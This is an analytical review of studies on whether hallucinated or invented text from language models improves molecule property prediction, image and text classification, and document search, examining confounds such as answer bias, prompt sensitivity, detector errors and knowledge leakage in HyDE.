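Half of PubChem's advantage over the formula alone comes from BBBP, where the average rose by almost 20 points. On HIV, the largest and most precise test, PubChem's facts did not help, and hallucinated text gave the higher score in 30 of the 49 pairings.

The PubChem descriptions contain a molecule's formula, atom count, weight and synonyms, and the synonyms may matter most. If a drug's name appeared in a model's training data, the model can use what that data contained about the drug, including whether it acts on the brain. The tests in which Li and colleagues hid names and structures suggest that models rely heavily on names. This would fit the HIV result, because that dataset comes from a mass screening of compounds by the US National Cancer Institute, and many of them probably have no familiar name. It fits the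 SIDER result less well, because PubChem's facts raised the average there by only 3.4 points even though all the molecules are marketed drugs.

PubChem also covers only 88% of the molecules. If the PubChem scores leave out the rest, they come from a slightly different test with better-known compounds. The comparison shows that accurate information can help these predictors much more than generated text usually did, but it does not isolate the effect of accuracy, because a drug's name and weight are a different kind of information from a description of its structure.

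### Why so many descriptions counted as "beneficial"

The share of descriptions that Yuan and colleagues counted as beneficial to Falcon3-Mamba varied greatly between tasks and roughly followed the share of molecules whose true answer is "no".

| Task | Descriptions counted as beneficial, average over generators | Molecules whose true answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | 80% | 96% |
| Tox21 | 67% | 86% |
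| ClinTox | 59% | 93% |
| SIDER | 36% | 48% |
| BBBP | 19% | 16% |

For each of two generators, 33 of the 205 BBBP descriptions (16.1%) were beneficial. The test set also has exactly 33 molecules whose true answer is "no". The simplest explanation is that almost any description made Falcon3-Mamba more confident in answering "No", whatever the molecule.

It is hard to interpret the finding that 85% of beneficial descriptions got the molecule's structure wrong, because Yuan and colleagues did not publish the same figure for descriptions that failed to help. If that figure were also 85%, then structural errors made no difference. If it were 50%, errors would be more common in the descriptions that helped, and that would need explaining. Labelling a random sample of the unhelpful descriptions would show which is the case.

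The evidence that the descriptions are hallucinated has a similar weakness, because it depends on their disagreement with MolT5. Li and colleagues tested several models on questions about molecules, using a score out of 100 that rewards correct scientific terms and penalises invented ones. Three sizes of MolT5, trained on such questions, scored between 44.74 and 60.13. GPT-4o, which saw only a few worked examples, scored 55.71. When GPT-4o and MolT5 disagree about a molecule, there is little reason to assume MolT5 is right.

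### Larger models did not gain more

Among the four Llama models, the larger ones seemed to benefit more from hallucinated text only when it was compared with MolT5's text, and that pattern depends largely on one score. The smallest model, 1B, scored 79.50 on ClinTox with MolT5's descriptions, but no higher than 60.02 on any other task with any text. The ClinTox score depends on 11 toxic molecules, and it makes MolT5's text look unusually good for the smallest model.

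| Predictor | Gain over SMILES alone | Gain over MolT5 text | Gain over MolT5 text, without ClinTox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +11.6 | −2.2 | +2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.0 | +0.4 | +1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +12.4 | +7.8 | +4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +5.4 | +2.3 | +4.2 |

Without ClinTox, the gains over MolT5's text differ by at most three points, which is too little to establish a trend. The gains over the formula alone fall, rise and fall again as the models get larger, and are more closely related to starting score than to size. The 1B and 8B models started lowest, at about 41, and gained the most.

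### What would nonsense have done?

The study did not test irrelevant or meaningless text, and it did not compare a false description with a corrected copy. These gaps matter because prompt changes that add no relevant content can also change a model's scores a lot.

The best-known evidence is a 2024 study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, who changed only superficial features of prompts, such as spacing, capitalization and separators. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, these changes shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, one of the models in the molecule study, the median difference between the best and worst format was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst wordings for Llama-2-70B-chat.

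Newer models still have the problem. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by about 2%, and such variation was large enough to change how models ranked.

These figures are not directly comparable with the molecule scores, because accuracy changes whenever a prompt makes a model answer "Yes" more often, whereas ROC-AUC changes only if the ranking of the molecules does. Researchers also disagree about how sensitive models are. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring methods that fail to match differently worded answers with the correct one, and recommends having a language model judge the answers instead. The molecule study compared the probabilities of two permitted words rather than judging written answers. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues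 (2026) mention that critics also suspect scoring by probabilities of exaggerating the effect. If the critics are right, the molecule scores may be especially prone to changes that have little to do with chemistry.

Batorski and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the missing control. They had a language model write instructions unrelated to the task and used a list of forbidden words to reject any that mentioned the task's subject. They tried the instructions on questions with known answers, kept the best five, had the model write variations on them, and repeated the process. They then tested the best instructions on new questions. With these irrelevant instructions, Qwen3.5-27B answered 73.24% of questions correctly on average across seven benchmarks, compared with 59.79% with a standard request to reason step by step and 67.99% with an automatic prompt optimiser that was given the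 task. For three smaller models, the irrelevant instructions did about as well as the best alternative.

Even gibberish could improve a model's score. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.19% with prompts made mostly of meaningless strings of characters and 41.11% with the best of seven standard prompts. But the smallest model did worse with gibberish than with the best standard prompt. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) also cites work in which long meaningless sequences improved performance on certain tasks.

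Batorski and colleagues used labelled data to search for their prompts, so arbitrary nonsense would probably help much less. Still, choosing the best of seven generators for each predictor is a small search of the same kind. The winning prompts also worked poorly elsewhere. With a prompt found for medical questions, OLMo-3-7B scored 14.21% on school mathematics problems, compared with 89.66% with the prompt found for those problems. The effect of GPT-3.5's descriptions also varied by model. They helped Llama-3.1-8B more than any other generator's text did, but lowered Ministral's score by almost 7 points.

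Content controls are feasible for molecules. In *Multi-Granular Rationale-Guided Molecular LLM for Property Prediction*, Park, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to read a short list of the parts of a molecule that matter most for a property. A second program, trained on the task, chose the parts and tagged each one as pushing the prediction higher or lower. To check whether the model used this text, Park and colleagues reversed every tag and changed nothing else. The model's BBBP score fell from 71.3 to 29.2, so it was following the tags even when they were wrong.

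They then kept the tags and replaced each named part with a random one. The text now described the structure falsely, but the score fell only to 67.5. Predictions can therefore be good even when the text contains many structural errors, because something else in the text carries the information. That model had learned to rely on its list during training, so its results don't show how an untrained Llama-3.1-8B uses a description. Editing the descriptions in the same way would test this.

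### How far is 60% from useful?

Park and colleagues also report scores for trained systems on the five MoleculeNet datasets. These scores are only roughly comparable with those in the earlier study, because Park and colleagues divided the data differently and averaged scores across all the questions in SIDER and Tox21 instead of picking one.

| System | HIV | BBBP | ClinTox | SIDER | Tox21 | Average |
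|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SMILES alone | 38.1 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 52.7 | 44.9 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-3.5's text | 64.7 | 47.2 | 73.2 | 55.6 | 59.7 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, SMILES alone | 67.8 | 53.1 | 63.0 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 61.2 |
| nach0, a chemistry language model | 76.1 | 71.0 | 49.0 | 52.8 | 50.7 | 59.9 |
| Park and colleagues' model | 72.0 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 63.3 | 74.2 | 71.0 |
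| MolCLR, trained on each task | 75.1 | 73.1 | 86.3 | 61.4 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

With GPT-3.5's descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as nach0, which had the best average of the five ready-made chemistry language models that Park and colleagues tested. That is respectable for a general model with no training on the tasks. But training helped much more than descriptions did. When Park and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the formula alone, it scored 74.3 on HIV and 70.1 on BBBP. MolCLR, which takes the molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, averaged about 14 points more than Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-3.5's descriptions.

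The difference matters because chemists can test only the top of a ranked list. If the scores of active and inactive molecules follow two bell curves of equal width, a chemist who tested the top 1% of the HIV set (41 molecules) would find about 4 active ones at a ROC-AUC of 60% and about 12 at 75%. A random 41 would include about 2.

*Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared methods on this kind of selection. The baseline was a random forest, an older technique that combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 500. Basu and Chakraborty tested 28 language model set-ups, half of them with a few worked examples, on HIV and Tox21. None did better than taking the molecules the random forest ranked highest, even though half of the set-ups included the forest's predictions in the prompt. The forest had the advantage of training on more than 33,000 labelled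 compounds. Basu and Chakraborty chose this uneven comparison because a drug company would normally have such a program already.

General models newer than those in the hallucination study predict some molecular properties well. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which are no longer current. Given only a molecule's formula and no examples, the largest models predicted solubility with a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90 with the measured values. For the energy needed to break a molecule into atoms, most models' correlation was near zero. Even the largest models did not outperform established trained programs.

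A good classifier might still benefit from generated descriptions. Lee, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RAG-Enhanced Collaborative LLM Agents for Drug Discovery* by training SciBERT, a small language model, on SMILES strings with and without added descriptions. The table gives SciBERT's ROC-AUC on the three tasks that were also in the earlier study.

| Input to the classifier | BBBP | SIDER | ClinTox |
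|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES alone | 70.95 | 60.80 | 91.62 |
| With GPT-4o's descriptions | 66.43 | 60.41 | 88.13 |
| With MolT5's descriptions | 69.77 | 57.20 | 87.91 |
| With descriptions based on retrieved facts | 72.28 | 66.42 | 93.80 |

GPT-4o's descriptions had helped the untrained predictors most, but they lowered the trained classifier's score on all three tasks, though the drop on SIDER is well within the variation between runs. The descriptions in the last row came from a system that looks up a molecule and its closest relatives in chemical databases before writing. They raised all three scores, by 1.3 to 5.6 points.

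## What happens when true and false descriptions are compared directly?

In the molecule experiments, the accurate text and the hallucinated text came from different sources. In a July 2026 paper for the European Conference on Computer Vision, He and colleagues had one source write both. They tested nine models on nine tasks, five with text inputs and four with images. On the text tasks, the models did about as well with hallucinated captions as with faithful ones. On the image tasks, hallucinated captions gave higher accuracy in 14 of 16 comparisons, by up to 17 points. This is better evidence that false text can help than the molecule experiments provide. But the captions in a pair can differ in ways other than truth, and most of the gain disappears at other temperatures and caption lengths.

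### One prompt, two captions

The generator receives an input with a simple request, such as "Describe this image in natural language", and writes several captions using the same settings each time. Because it picks its words partly at random, some captions contain errors that others don't.

Three detectors then judge each caption, and the majority vote labels it faithful or hallucinated. Each detector is a set of instructions to a language model. The first has the model split the caption into separate claims and check each one. The second has it judge the caption as a whole. The third has it paraphrase the caption twice, to make the meaning clearer, before judging it.

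When an input has both a hallucinated and a faithful caption, He and colleagues keep the pair, and the predictor answers the question once with each caption. The accuracy gap is the predictor's accuracy with hallucinated captions minus its accuracy with faithful ones. Inputs it gets right with both captions, or wrong with both, don't affect the gap, so the gap equals the share of inputs it gets right only with the hallucinated caption minus the share it gets right only with the faithful one. For example, if those shares are 26% and 14%, the gap is 12 points.

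The test includes an input only if the generator described it well on some attempts and badly on others. This excludes inputs that the generator always described correctly, so the results apply to cases where its descriptions varied in accuracy.

### Text tasks: no overall gain

The table gives the gap in percentage points for each text task. A positive number means that the hallucinated captions did better.

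| Question | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this peptide (a short protein) act against cancer? | +3.8 | +4.1 | +1.4 | −7.2 | +1.2 | −3.8 | −3.5 |
| Does this molecule cross the blood–brain barrier? (BBBP) | +6.7 | −3.2 | +0.9 | −6.0 | +0.2 | −13.8 | −11.7 |
| Does this C code have a security flaw? | −2.4 | −1.5 | +4.2 | +0.7 | +6.3 | +1.0 | −2.6 |
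| Do the facts support this legal claim? | −0.7 | +2.6 | +1.9 | +0.9 | +1.2 | −3.5 | −4.1 |
| Does this statement follow from the given rules? | +5.5 | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.7 | −2.2 | +0.7 | +3.6 |

Hallucinated captions did better than true ones in 20 of the 35 model-task pairs, but they lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on average. Claude 3 Sonnet gained a little on every task. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, lost accuracy in seven of their ten pairs.

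Their largest losses were on BBBP. They were the most accurate of the seven models with faithful captions, at 73.3% and 70.5%, but fell to 59.5% and 58.9% with hallucinated ones, about the same as most of the others. GPT-4o instead rose from 61.7% to 68.3%. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) reports that 1,560 of the 2,039 molecules in the full BBBP dataset cross the blood-brain barrier, so always answering "yes" would be right 76.5% of the time. No model reached that figure with either kind of caption, though the molecules that He and colleagues tested may have included a different proportion that cross.

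They don't report how many cases each task contained, but 27 of their 28 scores on the legal and logic tasks are within 0.01 points of a whole multiple of 1/580, which would fit 116 cases, each run five times. An accuracy of 70% on 116 cases has a standard error of about 4 points, so most of the changes in the last two rows are too small to interpret.

### Image tasks: large gains on two of four

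The image tasks use yes/no questions about everyday photographs (GQA), depth images of objects that a robot may or may not be able to grasp (Dex-Net), close-up photographs of skin lesions that may be melanoma (ISIC), and tomato leaves with early or late blight (PlantVillage). Each cell shows accuracy with faithful captions, then with hallucinated ones.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen-VL-Max |
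|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 71.4 → 74.2 | 62.0 → 61.0 | 75.2 → 75.7 | 69.9 → 67.9 |
| Robot grasping | 53.3 → 55.8 | 50.3 → 50.7 | 49.9 → 51.2 | 51.5 → 54.1 |
| Skin lesions | 63.9 → 75.6 | 54.2 → 61.0 | 67.2 → 67.9 | 58.7 → 75.6 |
| Tomato blight | 62.7 → 77.4 | 55.3 → 72.5 | 62.7 → 71.0 | 67.8 → 77.7 |

Skin lesions and tomato blight account for 92% of the total gain. The average gain on the other two tasks was 0.9 points. The gains differ more sharply between the two diagnostic tasks and all the others than between text and images. GPT-4o gained an average of 2.6 points on the five text tasks and 2.7 points on photographs and robot grasping. He et al. present their results as a contrast between text and images, which they attribute to images often leaving important details unclear.

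Hallucinated captions also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on parts of two general tests of visual understanding, by an average of 4.5 points on MMStar and 3.2 points on MMBench. Accuracy rose in all eight categories of question. The captions may therefore help modestly on other kinds of images too, although the paper gives no margins of error for these tests.

He and colleagues report p-values for GPT-4o's nine main results. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the kind of caption had no effect. It is 0.0015 for skin lesions and about 3 in a billion for tomato blight. The tomato figure is too small to come from comparing five pairs of runs, given how much the accuracy varied between runs. The calculation may have treated individual images as separate observations, and perhaps counted each image once per run, which would exaggerate the certainty.

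### Random sorting and reworded prompts

If the sorting and pairing procedure created a gap by itself, random sorting should create one too. He and colleagues replaced the detectors with a random choice and found gaps of only 0.2 to 1.2 points on four tasks, none statistically significant. So the detectors pick out some property of the captions that affects the answers. The test cannot show that this property is falsehood, because the detectors might be sorting captions by how specific or confidently worded they are.

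The paper doesn't name the predictor used in this test. If it was GPT-4o, the randomly sorted captions gave lower accuracy on three of the four tasks than either kind of caption gave in the main experiment. On skin lesions, for example, accuracy was about 58%, compared with 63.9% for faithful captions and 75.6% for hallucinated ones. A random mixture of the two should score somewhere in between, so the two experiments probably used different images or settings.

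Rewording the prompts did not remove the effect either. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet still showed a positive gap on both diagnostic tasks with two paraphrases of the original prompt, but the size of the gap varied. GPT-4o's gap on tomato blight was 14.7 points with the original prompt and 28.0 and 9.9 with the paraphrases. On skin lesions, it fell from 11.8 points to about 5 with each paraphrase.

### Can the detectors recognise a false caption?

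The detectors were about 82% accurate on TruthfulQA, which contains no images. He and colleagues also labelled 180 captions by hand, 20 from each task, and report that the detectors agreed with 83.72% of those labels. No whole number of captions out of 180 gives that percentage (150 would be 83.33% and 151 would be 83.89%), so some captions may have been left out of the count.

If each label is right 84% of the time and errors are independent, about 70% of the pairs contain one faithful and one hallucinated caption, correctly labelled. In another 27%, both captions are faithful or both are hallucinated, and in 3% the labels are swapped. Random errors like these would shrink the gap, so the true effect could be larger than the reported one.

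Systematic errors are more worrying. In one version that He and colleagues mention, only the detector that judges a caption as a whole looks at the image. If the other two see only the caption, they can tell whether it is plausible but not whether it matches the image, and they can outvote the one that sees both. *HalDec-Bench* would be a better test than TruthfulQA. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had models write captions for images and then marked the hallucinated parts by hand.

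### Removing the hallucinated words

The masking test comes closest to showing whether the errors themselves help. In this test, He and colleagues used only the inputs that the predictor had got right with the hallucinated caption and wrong with the faithful one. They replaced the hallucinated words that had served as the main evidence with a neutral placeholder and asked the question again. Accuracy fell from nearly 100%, a result of how they had chosen the inputs, to 70% on tomato blight, 38% on skin lesions, 36% on robot grasping and 24% on peptides.

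Accuracy would have fallen somewhat even with nothing masked, because a predictor's answers vary between runs and a set of inputs chosen for its correct answers will include some lucky guesses. A predictor that tossed a coin would fall from 100% to 50% on a second attempt. But the three scores well below 50% suggest that the masked words had been influencing the answers.

These results don't show that the false words helped on balance. The gap is a difference between two groups of inputs, and this test covers only one of them. It leaves out the inputs that the predictor got right only with the faithful caption. On those inputs, false words may have misled the predictor, and masking them might have raised its accuracy. He and colleagues also did not try masking an equally important true statement. Removing the main evidence from any caption would probably change many answers, whether or not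 the evidence was true.

The researchers also tested how much hallucination is best. GPT-4o wrote captions with weaker and stronger hallucinations, and the researchers created intermediate steps between these and the faithful captions. Accuracy rose with moderate hallucination, then fell as hallucination increased further. To place the captions on a scale from faithful to strongly hallucinated, they used SBERT, a program that represents a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. A "stronger" hallucination may therefore be one whose meaning is further from that of the faithful caption, which doesn't necessarily mean it has more errors.

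### The skin lesion and the naphthalene

He and colleagues describe four cases in which the hallucinated caption led to the right answer. In one, the predictor has to decide whether a skin lesion is melanoma. The faithful caption mentions asymmetry and irregular borders, and the predictor wrongly answers that the lesion is malignant. The hallucinated caption adds a blood vessel feature that the image does not clearly show. The predictor takes this as a sign of seborrheic keratosis, a harmless wart-like growth, and correctly answers that the lesion is benign.

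The faithful caption was accurate but misleading. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) explains that melanomas usually look chaotic and ordinary moles are usually symmetric, but some benign growths can look like melanoma. For such a growth, a correct list of suspicious features will suggest melanoma. The false caption happened to suggest a benign growth.

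In another case, from BBBP, the faithful caption describes the molecule as a biphenyl, two benzene rings joined by a single bond, with a positively charged nitrogen group. The predictor reasons that the molecule's size and charge will keep it out of the brain and wrongly answers "no". The hallucinated caption describes the core as naphthalene, two benzene rings fused along one side. The predictor concludes that the molecule dissolves well in fat, which helps it cross the blood-brain barrier, and correctly answers "yes".

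The false detail is unlikely to have caused the improvement. Biphenyl dissolves in fat at least as readily as naphthalene, so confusing the two gives no chemical reason to change "no" to "yes". The difference in emphasis probably mattered more, since one caption focused on the charge and the other on the rings. An accurate caption that focused on the biphenyl rings might have worked just as well.

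In the tomato case, both captions mention the leaf's darkened edges, but only the hallucinated one clearly links them to late blight, the correct answer. In the robot case, the hallucinated caption wrongly describes a depth image as the outline of a wheeled robot, while the faithful caption describes grey gradients and claw-like shapes. The predictor correctly answers that it could grasp the "robot". In all four cases, the hallucinated caption gave the predictor a more definite reason to choose the right answer.

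The written reasoning in these examples is weak evidence of how the predictor decided, because the prompts ask for "yes or no" first and a step-by-step explanation afterwards. A model such as GPT-4o writes text in order, so the explanation cannot affect the answer.

The same problem affects an analysis of hallucinations inside the explanations. He et al. sorted the explanations by where the first hallucination appeared and found that answers were often more accurate when the explanation contained one. On skin lesions, Claude 3 Sonnet was right 80.1% of the time when its explanation contained no hallucination, and more often in every other group. Its overall accuracy must then have been above 80%, but in the main results it was 54% with faithful captions and 61% with hallucinated ones. The paper does not explain the difference.

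### Does the caption hint at the answer?

The cases suggest another explanation for the gains. Hallucinated captions may state a diagnosis more often, or favour one of the two answers. In Park and colleagues' experiment with reversed tags, the model followed the tags even when they were wrong, which shows that such hints can strongly affect predictions. Accuracy can therefore rise if hallucinated captions shift a predictor towards the more common answer or correct an existing bias, even if they contain no useful information about individual images.

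The tomato task shows how large this effect could be. *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (Hilal, Sofi and Goel, 2026) lists 1,000 PlantVillage images of tomato leaves with early blight and 1,910 with late blight, so always answering "late blight" would be right 65.6% of the time on the full set. With faithful captions, three of the four models scored less than that. If the test had the same mix, captions that made Claude 3 Sonnet answer "late blight" every time would have raised its accuracy from 55.3% to 65.6%, more than half of its actual gain. But all four models scored above 70% with hallucinated captions, so always answering "late blight" cannot fully explain the results.

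There is direct evidence that GPT-4o overdiagnoses melanoma in images of skin lesions, a bias that a hint could correct. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of ChatGPT-4 Omni and ChatGPT-4 Turbo*, Sattler, Chetla and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 500 images of melanoma and 500 of other lesions, without captions. The images came from HAM10000, the collection that He and colleagues cite for their skin-lesion task. GPT-4o recognised 96.8% of the melanomas but correctly identified only 18.4% of the other lesions as not melanoma, for an overall accuracy of 57.7%.

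A general nudge towards "benign" could improve such a model considerably. If GPT-4o's suspicion scores for melanomas and other lesions follow two bell curves of equal width, the results of Sattler and colleagues imply that its threshold for calling a lesion melanoma is far too low. Moving the threshold to the best point would then raise its accuracy on an even mix of melanomas and other lesions from 58% to about 68%, without any new information about the lesions. In the caption experiment, GPT-4o gained 11.8 points on skin lesions.

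*Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in distinguishing melanoma from nevi* tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on close-up images of melanomas and ordinary moles. GPT-4o recognised 96.5% of the melanomas and correctly classified 53.7% of the moles as benign. Gemini had the opposite bias, recognising 56.4% of the melanomas and 98.8% of the moles. A nudge towards "benign" should therefore help GPT-4o much more than Gemini. The gains from hallucinated captions fit that prediction, at 11.8 points for GPT-4o and 0.7 for Gemini. Two models are too few to show that this bias explains the gains, especially since the studies used different prompts.

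He and colleagues could test this explanation with the answers they already have. Their paper reports only overall accuracy, which combines errors on melanomas with errors on benign lesions. Separate figures would show whether hallucinated captions help the predictor tell the two apart or just make it answer "benign" more often. They could also have a separate model guess the answer from each caption without the image. Comparing only pairs in which both captions suggest the same answer equally strongly would come much closer to isolating the effect of truth.

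### The gain depends on the settings

The main experiments used a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 256 tokens, the same settings as in the molecule study. He and colleagues also varied each setting while holding the other fixed. The table gives the resulting gaps in percentage points.

| Task | Main setting | Temp. 0.0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.9 | 128 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
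| Tomato blight | +14.7 | +2.3 | −4.5 | +1.5 | −4.7 | +7.9 | +9.5 |
| Skin lesions | +11.8 | +9.3 | −5.1 | +3.7 | −2.1 | +1.3 | −0.5 |
| Robot grasping | +2.5 | +0.1 | +1.9 | +0.1 | +1.6 | −2.0 | +1.9 |
| Peptides | +3.8 | −4.3 | +0.1 | −5.0 | +0.2 | +4.5 | −0.1 |

The average gap is 8.2 points at the main setting and 0.7 points across the other 24 cells, where nine of the gaps are negative. He and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that captions are too cautious at low temperatures and too erratic at high ones. If so, the gap should grow steadily up to a temperature of 0.6 and then shrink. On skin lesions, it instead goes from +9.3 to −5.1 to +11.8 to +3.7 as the temperature rises, which looks more like noise or a change in which images stayed in the test.

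The result at temperature 0 is particularly odd. At that setting, a model always chooses the most probable word, so it should write nearly the same caption on every attempt. Few inputs should then yield both a faithful and a hallucinated caption, and the captions in a pair should be almost identical. The paper does not explain how such similar captions could produce a gap of 9.3 points.

The pattern is no clearer across model sizes. He and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that reads images, on a task they did not name.

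| Model | Faithful captions | Hallucinated captions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.0 | 52.8 | −6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 59.4 | 68.7 | +9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5 | 68.6 | −4.9 |

The highest score came from the largest model with faithful captions. He and colleagues suggest that a mid-sized model can benefit from the extra hints, while a faithful caption already gives a very large model enough information. This explanation is a guess, since the comparison included only three models.

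### Would no caption have been better?

He and colleagues included a condition with no caption in their design, but they report no results for it in the paper or its appendix. Readers can therefore tell which kind of caption did better, but not whether either did better than no caption. For skin lesions, the 57.7% figure from Sattler and colleagues cannot serve as the missing baseline, because they used a different prompt and possibly a different mix of lesions. Prompt wording greatly affected accuracy in their study. On another set of images without melanoma, GPT-4o was right 25.3% of the time when the prompt offered two options and 6.6% when it did not.

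He and colleagues warn against reading their results as "advocating hallucination as a deliberate inference strategy", and note that false cues may mislead a model in other settings. They therefore suggest that a system should be able to fall back on the faithful caption.

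## Where else has invented text improved a classifier or a search?

The strongest evidence comes from search, where a program can find relevant documents more easily if a language model first makes up an answer to the query and the program looks for real documents that resemble it. Researchers have also reported benefits from invented reader comments, descriptions of object classes, guesses about hidden objects and background knowledge. But true facts the model had already learned seem to explain much of the benefit in search, and in image classification random words worked as well as a model's descriptions. None of this work shows that false statements help because they are false.

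### Searching with a made-up answer

Many search programs turn each document into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. They do the same with the query and return the documents with the closest vectors. But a query is usually a short question and a useful document is usually a long answer, so their vectors may be far apart. Developers can correct this by training the program on queries paired with relevant documents, but people have to label those pairs.

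Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, avoided the need for labels with a method called HyDE, short for hypothetical document embeddings. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, receives the query and an instruction such as "write a paragraph that answers the question". It writes N passages, which may contain errors. A program called Contriever, which learned without relevance labels, then turns each passage d and the query q into vectors, and HyDE averages them:

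search vector = (f(d₁) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)) / (N + 1)

Here f stands for Contriever. HyDE returns the real documents whose vectors are closest to this average and discards the invented passages.

Suppose someone asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the invented passage gives 1899 instead of 1889. The vector summarises the whole passage in a fixed number of values, so it mostly reflects the subject, and one wrong digit hardly changes it. The search still finds real documents about the tower's opening, and those give the correct year. An error about the subject would do more harm, because if the passage described Blackpool Tower, the search would find documents about Blackpool.

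Gao and colleagues likewise think that the compression filters out hallucinated details. Their main experiments compare HyDE with a search on the query alone, so they don't measure how much the errors hurt the search results or how a nonsense passage would have affected them.

The table gives some of their results. The measure, nDCG@10, scores the list of the first ten documents from 0 to 100, and relevant documents count more the nearer they are to the top. BM25 is an older method that matches keywords.

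| Test | BM25 | Contriever, query alone | HyDE | Contriever trained on labelled searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, 2019 set | 50.6 | 44.5 | 61.3 | 62.1 |
| Web search, 2020 set | 48.0 | 42.1 | 57.9 | 63.2 |
| Covid-19 research | 59.5 | 27.3 | 59.3 | 59.6 |
| Scientific claims | 67.9 | 64.9 | 69.1 | 67.7 |
| Financial questions | 23.6 | 24.5 | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| News | 39.5 | 34.8 | 44.0 | 42.8 |

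HyDE beat Contriever on every test, including searches in Swahili, Korean, Japanese and Bengali. These gains are larger and more consistent than those in the molecule experiments.

Better generators helped more. On the 2019 web searches, HyDE scored 48.9 with passages from an 11-billion-parameter model, 53.8 with a 52-billion-parameter model and 61.3 with InstructGPT, which has 175 billion parameters. Larger models usually get more facts right, so this pattern suggests that the accurate parts of the passages were useful, although the three models also differed in their training. When Gao and colleagues used the version of Contriever trained on labelled searches, the smallest model's passages lowered Contriever's score from 62.1 to 60.2, while InstructGPT's raised it to 67.4.

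### Did the model already know the answer?

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, asked whether the passages were really hypothetical. A model trained on Wikipedia might reproduce what it had learned, which would make closely matching text easy to find.

They tested seven models on three collections of claims for fact-checking. People had already identified the evidence for or against each claim. A generated passage counted as a match if GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, judged that this evidence supported at least one sentence in the passage. Depending on the model, method and collection, 28% to 84% of claims had a matching passage.

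The table shows HyDE's results when GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages. Each number is the percentage of the relevant evidence that appeared in the first five search results.

| Search | FEVER (Wikipedia) | SciFact (research papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Query alone, all claims | 26.8 | 55.1 |
| HyDE, all claims | 37.3 | 61.2 |
| HyDE, claims with a matching passage | 40.0 | 68.4 |
| HyDE, claims without one | 23.4 | 50.8 |

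When HyDE's invented passage contained nothing that the evidence supported, HyDE did worse than a plain search did on the full set of claims. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the method may depend on what the model already knows, which could make it less useful for new or obscure subjects. They don't claim to have traced that knowledge to particular training documents.

The comparison lacks plain search's score on the unmatched claims alone. Those claims may concern obscure subjects that are hard for any search. If plain search found only 15% of the evidence for them on FEVER, HyDE's 23.4% would be a large improvement. With HyDE, four of the seven models did better on their unmatched FEVER claims than plain search did on all claims. None did so with Query2doc, a similar method that adds an invented passage to a keyword search. The model's knowledge therefore probably explains much of HyDE's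 gain, but perhaps not all of it.

A passage counts as matching if the evidence supports just one of its sentences, so it may still contain errors. Details missing from the evidence may also be correct. For example, a passage about the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg gave the years of two cancers listed in the evidence and mentioned a later lung cancer that the evidence did not cover. One unmatched passage was an article that agreed with a false claim that US deaths in 2020 were much the same as in the previous five years. A passage like that could steer the search towards documents that repeat the mistake.

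The better searches improved classification only slightly. GPT-4o-mini used the five documents from each search to classify the claim as supported, refuted or undecided. HyDE raised its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by 1.8 to 2.8 points on the three collections.

*Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) describes a way to rely less on invented passages. A language model judges which documents are relevant, and these judgements help to refine the search, a technique known as relevance feedback.

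### Comments from readers who don't exist

Readers' comments can help a program recognise fake news, but a new article may have few of them. Two systems from 2024, GenFEND and DELL, use a language model to write comments. According to *CogniDir* (2025), a study of detectors that use comments, GenFEND generates alternative comments and DELL simulates interactions between readers and news.

*Bridging Thoughts and Words* (2025) compared GenFEND with other detectors. GenFEND classified 63.8% of stories correctly on PolitiFact, a collection of political news, and 86.0% on GossipCop, which covers celebrities. A language model alone got 54.7% and 71.4%. These scores are for complete systems, so the difference doesn't show how much the invented comments contributed.

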